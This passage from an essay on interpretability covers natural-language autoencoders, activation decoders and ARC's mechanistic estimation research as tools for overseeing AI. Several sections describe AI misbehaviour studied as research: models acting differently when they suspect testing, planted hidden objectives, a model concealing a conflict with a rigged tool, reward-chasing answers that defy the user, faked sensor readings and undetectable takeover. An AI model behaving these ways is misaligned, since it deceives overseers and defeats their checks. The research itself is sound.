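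The descriptions also contained many false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about details, and true claims were more likely than false ones to recur in descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to be used to verify individual claims.

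In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that successfully reconstructing an activation from a description shows only that the description contains enough information to identify it. Suppose the first model wrote "careful carrying" for every sum ending in 5. The second could learn which activations go with that phrase and reconstruct them well, even though the phrase is false. Šekrst and Geld compare this with written reasoning, where training also produces text that accompanies a process without necessarily reporting it. Press and Golubev's chess motifs can likewise fit an engine's choices without describing its reasoning.

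Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found a related weakness in the score. Suppose one description is compatible with activations of −1 and 1, and another with a bell curve of values around 0 that has the same spread. The best single guess is 0 for both, with the same average squared error, so both descriptions get the same score. Their version rewards a description for how well it predicts the whole range of possible activations. In three families of open models, it kept the gains in information and slowed the growth of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found no such growth in their models, so the problem may depend on the model or the training.

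A true description of an activation may not explain what the model does with it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) separates accuracy from explanation and evaluates only whether each claim is true of the activation. For the sum 36 + 59, a description could correctly state that the activation encodes "near 92" without showing that the model uses this estimate to reach 95. Lindsey and colleagues needed a graph and interventions to study how the features work together.

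### Whether models know their own states better

A model might describe its own states better than an outsider could. Testing this requires comparing it with another model that has the same text and similar training, because a good description may reflect only what any capable reader could infer. Dietz and colleagues cite several studies with positive results. Some found that models had information about themselves that other models lacked, along with causal evidence linking their reports to their internal states. Others found that models explained their own computations better than different models did. Dietz and colleagues' own adapter flagged far more exploiting answers than an ordinary Llama 3.3 did, which they take as further evidence of inside knowledge. But the adapter had been trained to write such reviews and the ordinary model had not, so that training could also explain the difference.

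Researchers can also create an internal state whose meaning they know by adding a direction that represents some concept to a model's activations. They then ask the model what it notices. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Jack Lindsey found that models can sometimes name the concept. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same idea to test decoders, adding 58 concepts at different strengths.

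These findings are compatible with the arithmetic case. An added concept is one signal, and a model can name it without being able to describe how it performs a calculation with many steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku also had no special training in reporting its calculations. Such training might help, but it requires correct descriptions, which nobody has for most computations. Rewarding descriptions that merely sound right would favour accounts of the school method, as we would expect from Christiano's argument about Alice.

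A decoder made from the model under study may also share its blind spots. *Activation oracles significantly underperform without a safe …* reports that decoders made from two models that already had a planted habit, such as favouring Italian food, rarely identified the habit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had more success with an autoencoder made from a model with a hidden objective. Its descriptions often referred to the objective, which helped an auditing agent find it. The two studies used different models and methods, so they don't show when making a decoder from the model under study is a problem.

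### Using descriptions as leads

The main advantage of descriptions in words is that they can reveal things nobody thought to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message written in English. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to search the training data for a fault, and they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers. A probe could have tracked the user's supposed first language only if someone had already suspected that it mattered.

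Words are also easy to search and summarise, but some take more compute to produce than others. Reading a model's written reasoning takes almost no extra compute, and a decoder can answer a short question quickly. An autoencoder produces about 500 tokens for each activation, so using it to describe every token is impractical for texts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Probes and sparse autoencoders need much less compute to run on large amounts of text.

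A false description can be as fluent as a true one, so descriptions need an independent check. In another study of Opus 4.6, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculating tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. They also referred to deception, but only at the point where the model wrote the answer, which the researchers took to mean that it had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive anyone. An attribution graph supported the suggestion that the model had worked out the answer first. It showed features for a number ending in 91 before the model used the tool, and these influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. The researchers' interpretation of the references to deception is still based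 on where they appeared.

Editing a description provides another check. When Opus 4.6 was about to write a rhyme ending in "rabbit", the researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead. They reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. But the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit may simply have made that word more likely.

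A second experiment avoided this problem. Opus 4.6 had instructions stating that even numbers earned a reward, and it often gave an even number when a user asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the difference in the same way. The model then gave odd numbers more often, although the edit had not mentioned them. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model used.

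The hardest claims to check concern what a model believes, such as whether it suspects that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could measure how often the descriptions were wrong about a text by reading the text, but there is no such record of a model's suspicions, so they changed conditions that should affect those suspicions. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to look more like ordinary requests, signs of suspicion in the descriptions became less common or stayed the same in every test. When they pushed the model's activations towards suspicion, the signs became more common. The descriptions therefore seem to track changes in the model's suspicions, but they don't measure their strength. In one test, the model stated its suspicions openly more often than they appeared in the descriptions, partly because the descriptions covered only 50 tokens from each long answer.

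## Explanations written for computers and not for people

Decoders and autoencoders describe a network's internal state in words, and the descriptions may be false. *Competing with sampling*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in November 2025, described explanations written in a formal language instead. These explanations could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use them to answer questions about the network, such as how often it would do something catastrophic.

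An explanation written for a computer could use concepts alien to people, because nobody would have to understand it, but people would not learn those concepts from it either. A reader of Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) asked what such an explanation of a chess program would look like. Christiano answered that it should let people calculate how likely the program is to win from a given position, with less computation than playing games would take, but that it would not let anyone explain the rules of chess to a person.

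### Deducing an average from the weights

ARC asks about averages, such as the probability that a model's output is catastrophic. Suppose a second program, a catastrophe detector, labels each output 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The probability of a catastrophe is then the average label over all the inputs that might occur. People normally estimate such an average by sampling: they run the model on random inputs and average the labels. In mechanistic estimation, an algorithm instead deduces the average from the model's weights.

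ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but one of its researchers gives a working rule in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), which is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. For example, suppose a network reads 20 bits, so that it has 1,048,576 possible inputs, and a rough analysis of its weights suggests an average output of 0. Someone then runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001, because there is no reason yet to assume that the other inputs behave the same way. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes that there is a short explanation for this, and the estimator needs to be given that explanation before it can return the right answer.

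This makes sense, though it seems perverse for an ordinary network, when a model behaves well whenever it appears to be under test, because it would pass any number of tests.

### A lock with a million codes

Sampling also fails when the event is rare. Suppose exactly one of a lock's million codes opens it, so a random code works with probability p = 10⁻⁶. Someone who doesn't know this tries N = 1,000 random codes and reports the fraction that worked. The mean squared error of this estimate is

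p(1 − p)/N ≈ 10⁻⁶/10³ = 10⁻⁹

Someone else never touches the lock and reports a probability of zero. The squared error is p² = 10⁻¹², a thousand times smaller.

In about 999 of every 1,000 such experiments, no code works and the tester reports zero too. In the other one, a code works and the tester reports 1/1,000, which is a thousand times too high. This overestimate causes nearly all of the tester's error. The person who guessed zero has the smaller error, but that error is small only because p is small. That person knows nothing about the lock and would have guessed zero for a lock that never opens.

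Comparing the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) with p itself is more informative. By this measure, the guess of zero is off by 100% and the estimate from a thousand trials by about 3,200%. Sampling becomes more accurate than the guess only after about a million trials.

Knowledge of the mechanism helps much more. If an X-ray shows that the first digit must be 8, only 100,000 codes are left to try. If each of the six wheels has its own catch that can be tested separately, 60 tests are enough to find that one position in ten works on each wheel, so a random code opens the lock with probability (1/10)⁶, or exactly 10⁻⁶. ARC's example is a detector that sounds an alarm only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so the probability of an alarm is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that probability directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but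 about 3 million are enough to estimate the probability of each condition separately and multiply the results. The multiplication is valid only if the conditions are independent, which people can't learn from the absence of alarms.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, says that knowing the mechanism never has to be worse than sampling. For every type of network there is an estimator, and for every network of that type there is a string of "advice" about as long as the network's weights or shorter. Given the advice, the estimator meets three conditions for every number N:

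- It uses about as much computing as running the network on N random inputs.
- Its mean squared error is no larger than that of sampling, which is the variance of the network's output divided by N.
- It is mechanistic.

For the lock, a guess of zero would meet the second condition up to about a million trials and fail it after that, so requiring the condition to hold for every N rules out this guess.

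The advice describes structure that the estimator could not find in the time allowed. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits as input and a rough analysis suggests that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If only the first ten bits affect the output, the advice can include that fact, and the estimator can then run all 1,024 combinations of those bits and compute the exact average. The advice leaves out the 49% figure because no structure explains it.

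As stated so far, the principle allows advice that simply contains the answer. To rule this out, ARC requires the same advice to work for a question picked at random from a set too large for the advice to list every answer.

The principle is also only a claim that good advice exists. A second version, called "train and explain", is the claim that an algorithm can write the advice by tracking the network's training, using about as much computing as the training does. Training and explaining a network would then cost developers roughly twice as much as training alone, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe. ARC aims only to match sampling on networks in general, because some have little structure to exploit, but it expects to do much better on trained networks, which have a lot.

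### Networks with random weights

ARC's best results are for networks that have learned nothing. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied multilayer perceptrons, plain networks in which each neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. They gave the networks random weights and calculated the average output without running them on a single input:

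1. Start from the distribution of the inputs, which is a bell curve.
2. Calculate summary statistics for the first layer's activations. These include averages and how strongly pairs of neurons vary together, and can also include similar measures for groups of three or four.
3. Use these to calculate the same statistics for the next layer, and repeat up to the output.

With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for networks with four. For networks with eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues also proved that for any fixed number of layers, their method outperforms sampling if the layers are wide enough.

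They tested rare events by making the last step output 1 only when a value exceeded 3. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the method was off by less than 30% for probabilities near one in 570,000. Probabilities this small are far into the range where sampling does worse than guessing zero, so the method passes the lock test. It needs fewer arithmetic operations than sampling but often takes longer to run, which ARC attributes to unoptimised code.

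ARC hopes eventually to train models on mechanistic estimates. Ordinary training can't teach a model to avoid a disaster that never occurs in the training samples, but a mechanistic estimate might include that disaster. In a first trial, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

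The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares these results to the first step of a proof by induction, since every network starts with random weights. The next step would be to update the advice each time training changes the weights. The advice would have to include particular relationships among many neurons that training can make important, because the method for random networks does not account for them.

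ARC has made little progress on this step. In November 2025 it reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the last set of weights. In June 2026 one of its researchers wrote that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial problem of turning structure into advice, and called continued failure "a huge red flag". According to Christiano, explaining the AlgZoo networks would still be a huge milestone.

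### A contest in which sampling did better

In 2026 ARC invited outsiders to improve its methods. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* set the same task of estimating the average output of random networks within a fixed computing budget. It allowed any method, but ARC strongly expected the best ones to avoid sampling entirely.

The networks in Phase 1 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge had 32 layers of 256 neurons. *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling". AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, then switched to networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to give methods like ARC's a better chance. A good result for those methods in Phase 2 would therefore be weaker evidence that they work on deep networks, such as the largest language models.

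*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, includes one contestant's measurements, in which ARC's own method beat sampling by a factor of 46 with four layers but by only 1.3 with 32. Each layer adds a small error to the calculated averages that later layers don't shrink, so the errors accumulate. Several of the best published methods spread their sample inputs more evenly than chance would. Others used mechanistic calculations to support sampling. For example, one team used a quick calculation to find the neurons that are almost always on or off, then used its samples on the rest. The survey may miss the best ideas, because the teams at the top of the leaderboard published nothing.

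These results don't refute the matching sampling principle, which is that a good estimator exists, not that anyone has found it. No contest could refute it for the same reason, but a mathematical counterexample could, and one has already refuted a stronger conjecture. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues had conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does strictly better than sampling (*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, 2026). Sampling's error is proportional to 1/N, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so its total error over all budgets is infinite. The researchers hoped for estimators whose total is always finite and found some for several kinds of problem, but an internal OpenAI model disproved the general conjecture with a counterexample. The original principle, which only requires an estimator to match sampling, has not been disproved.

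### Whether every surprising behaviour has a reason

ARC's programme is based on the no-coincidence principle, a name that comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Under this principle, if a computation does something that would be wildly improbable according to a simple calculation, there is a structural reason. Christiano cites the record of mathematics and physics as evidence. When an experiment with simulated billiard balls or prime numbers gives a surprising result, people have nearly always found an analysis that predicts it.

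The computational no-coincidence conjecture is a precise version for reversible circuits, which turn each string of bits into a different string of the same length. Take strings of 30 bits. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs thoroughly, each of them has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 should do so. It would be astonishing if none did. For circuits on 3n bits with n zeros in place of ten, the conjecture says that there is a fast checking program that receives a circuit and some advice, and that

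- for every circuit with the astonishing property, some advice of moderate length makes the program accept;
- for 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

"Fast" and "moderate" mean that the time and the length grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size.

The program only has to recognise a kind of structure that random circuits almost always lack, not prove that the circuit has the property. This is weaker than requiring a short proof for every such circuit, which most complexity theorists think is impossible. For ARC, the circuit stands for a trained network, and the property stands for the network's success at a task. If the principle were false, a network might succeed for no reason that anyone could write down, even in a language for machines.

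David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, finds the principle dubious but somewhat plausible. His most worrying possible counterexample is the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every multiple of four, a square grid with that many rows can be filled with 1s and −1s so that any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for it. The principle therefore committed ARC to believing that either the conjecture is false or everyone has overlooked a simple reason for it to be true.

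### Christiano's two bets

Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026 and described its plan as two bets. One is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks very likely. The other is that finding the explanation of a network's behaviour is not much harder than finding the network. If so, gradient descent, the usual method of training, could find explanations too. Christiano calls this bet much riskier and puts it at "less than 50-50". He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If ARC fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

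The plan applies to models that report what they know. Suppose two models answer every training question truthfully, but one does so only when it believes it is in training. No training score can distinguish these models, as with the SmartVault's two reporters. Explanations of their accuracy would differ, because the second model's accuracy depends on its belief that it is in training. An estimator with that explanation could calculate how accurate the second model would be without the belief, and developers could train against the result.

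The estimator would output a number without putting the model's knowledge into human terms, so it would not be a direct translator. Christiano says the word "trying" would never appear in its output. If people asked how likely a chess program is to win, the estimator would give a lower number in games where the program isn't trying. To detect an attempt to seize control, people would ask for the probability that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated.

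This leaves out a takeover that no investigation would reveal, which poses the same problem as a perfect picture placed in front of the SmartVault's camera. Christiano concedes this. He hopes to define the diamond as whatever causes certain regularities in what people observe, but says that this is "far from a complete story". Both bets could therefore succeed without resolving the hardest SmartVault case.

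### Matolcsi's obstacles and ARC's replies

Matolcsi gives ARC's full plan about a 0% chance of succeeding, although he thinks the work may produce something useful along the way. His greatest worry is facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, but its weights can show only that the pairing was common in the training text. An explanation has to include such facts as assumptions. But if it can also assume that "the model behaves well when asked to", it explains nothing that matters for safety, and Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts may be assumed.

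Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC no longer needs a line between facts that must be explained and facts that can simply be accepted. In a purely computational setting, such as a chess program playing a known opponent, the explanation has to account for everything. When a model learns from real data, the search for an explanation would accept facts about the data and prefer simple ones. It would accept "Obama follows Barack", which is simple, but not "This model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself. This answer is reasonable in principle, but ARC has not yet tried it on any model.

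Matolcsi also asked how to direct the search. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory that connects the two. A search that rewards deeper explanations might put all its effort into rediscovering Newton's law of gravity, which the model never learned, and miss a deception that the model did learn. The example is realistic, because the orbit transformer predicted the motion of planets very well without any sign of having learned that law.

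Christiano answers that ARC no longer tries to explain chosen facts one by one. A single explanation, about as large as the network, should capture all of the network's learned structure. The estimator handles the remaining detail by running for longer. He admits that a version of the problem remains for facts about the data, where ARC wants to learn roughly what the model learned. He expects that learning whatever helps predict the model's training score would achieve this.

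A third obstacle is that some explanations appeal to goals. People expect food in a shop because its staff are competent and it is their job to stock the shelves. One could likewise explain the SmartVault by saying that a competent AI wants the camera to show a diamond, so the camera will show one. This explanation applies equally to an AI that protects the diamond and one that fakes the picture. The same problem arises if the AI hires people or builds another AI to do the work. Christiano agrees that an AI which builds another one can't be certain how the new one will behave, and says that ARC promises methods for aligning a given system but no guarantee about every system that follows. This limits what ARC claims but leaves open how much an explanation may rely on goals.

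Matolcsi said he would change his mind if ARC found one method that explains several networks doing different algorithmic tasks. He would be "extremely impressed" and would have some hope for realistic models.

### Hidden behaviour that inspection can't find

Under assumptions that most cryptographers accept, a network can contain hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection of its finished weights would find. It is unclear whether this matters for ordinary training, because the theory concerns networks that someone has deliberately disguised, and nobody has shown that gradient descent produces such networks. Researchers have found readable structure in many ordinary networks, including Othello-GPT and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they can't tell from those successes how much they missed.

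To handle the worst case, ARC plans to watch the network train and record each structure as it forms. This would make the method hard to apply to networks that already exist. Matolcsi points out that a company might keep adapting an old model instead of training a new one, in which case ARC would have missed most of the training.

### Proofs that nobody has to understand

Mathematicians already rely on some reasoning that no person has followed. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. A checking program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones, so the theorem is established even if no reader understands why it is true.

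A reader still has to understand what the theorem states. In November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof of infinite speeds with no outside force, which is a different theorem. Someone who can follow neither proof can still compare the two statements and see the difference.

ARC's estimates would offer less certainty than compact proofs. A proof checker rejects a false step, but ARC does not require its estimator to verify the advice, so false advice could produce a false estimate. ARC argues that verification is unnecessary if the algorithm that writes the advice is accurate on average over many training runs. The estimator also treats small errors as unrelated unless the advice gives a reason not to, which compact proofs do not do. This may allow estimates for networks too complicated for any useful proof, but the estimates would sometimes be wrong without warning.

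Both methods require the question to be written in mathematical form first, and "the model is honest" has no agreed formal statement. Friedl and colleagues' definition requires a diagram of the AI's beliefs, and nobody knows how to get one from a language model's weights. Two researchers with different diagrams could prove opposite theorems about the same model, and a checking program would accept both.

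ARC can ask a formal question by replacing the concept with a detector and asking how often the model makes the detector output 1 on inputs from a third program. The model, the detector and the input program are all mathematical objects, so the question has a definite answer. But the detector is probably a neural network too, and if a perfect picture of the diamond fools it, the correct answer to the formal question will still be that the diamond is safe.
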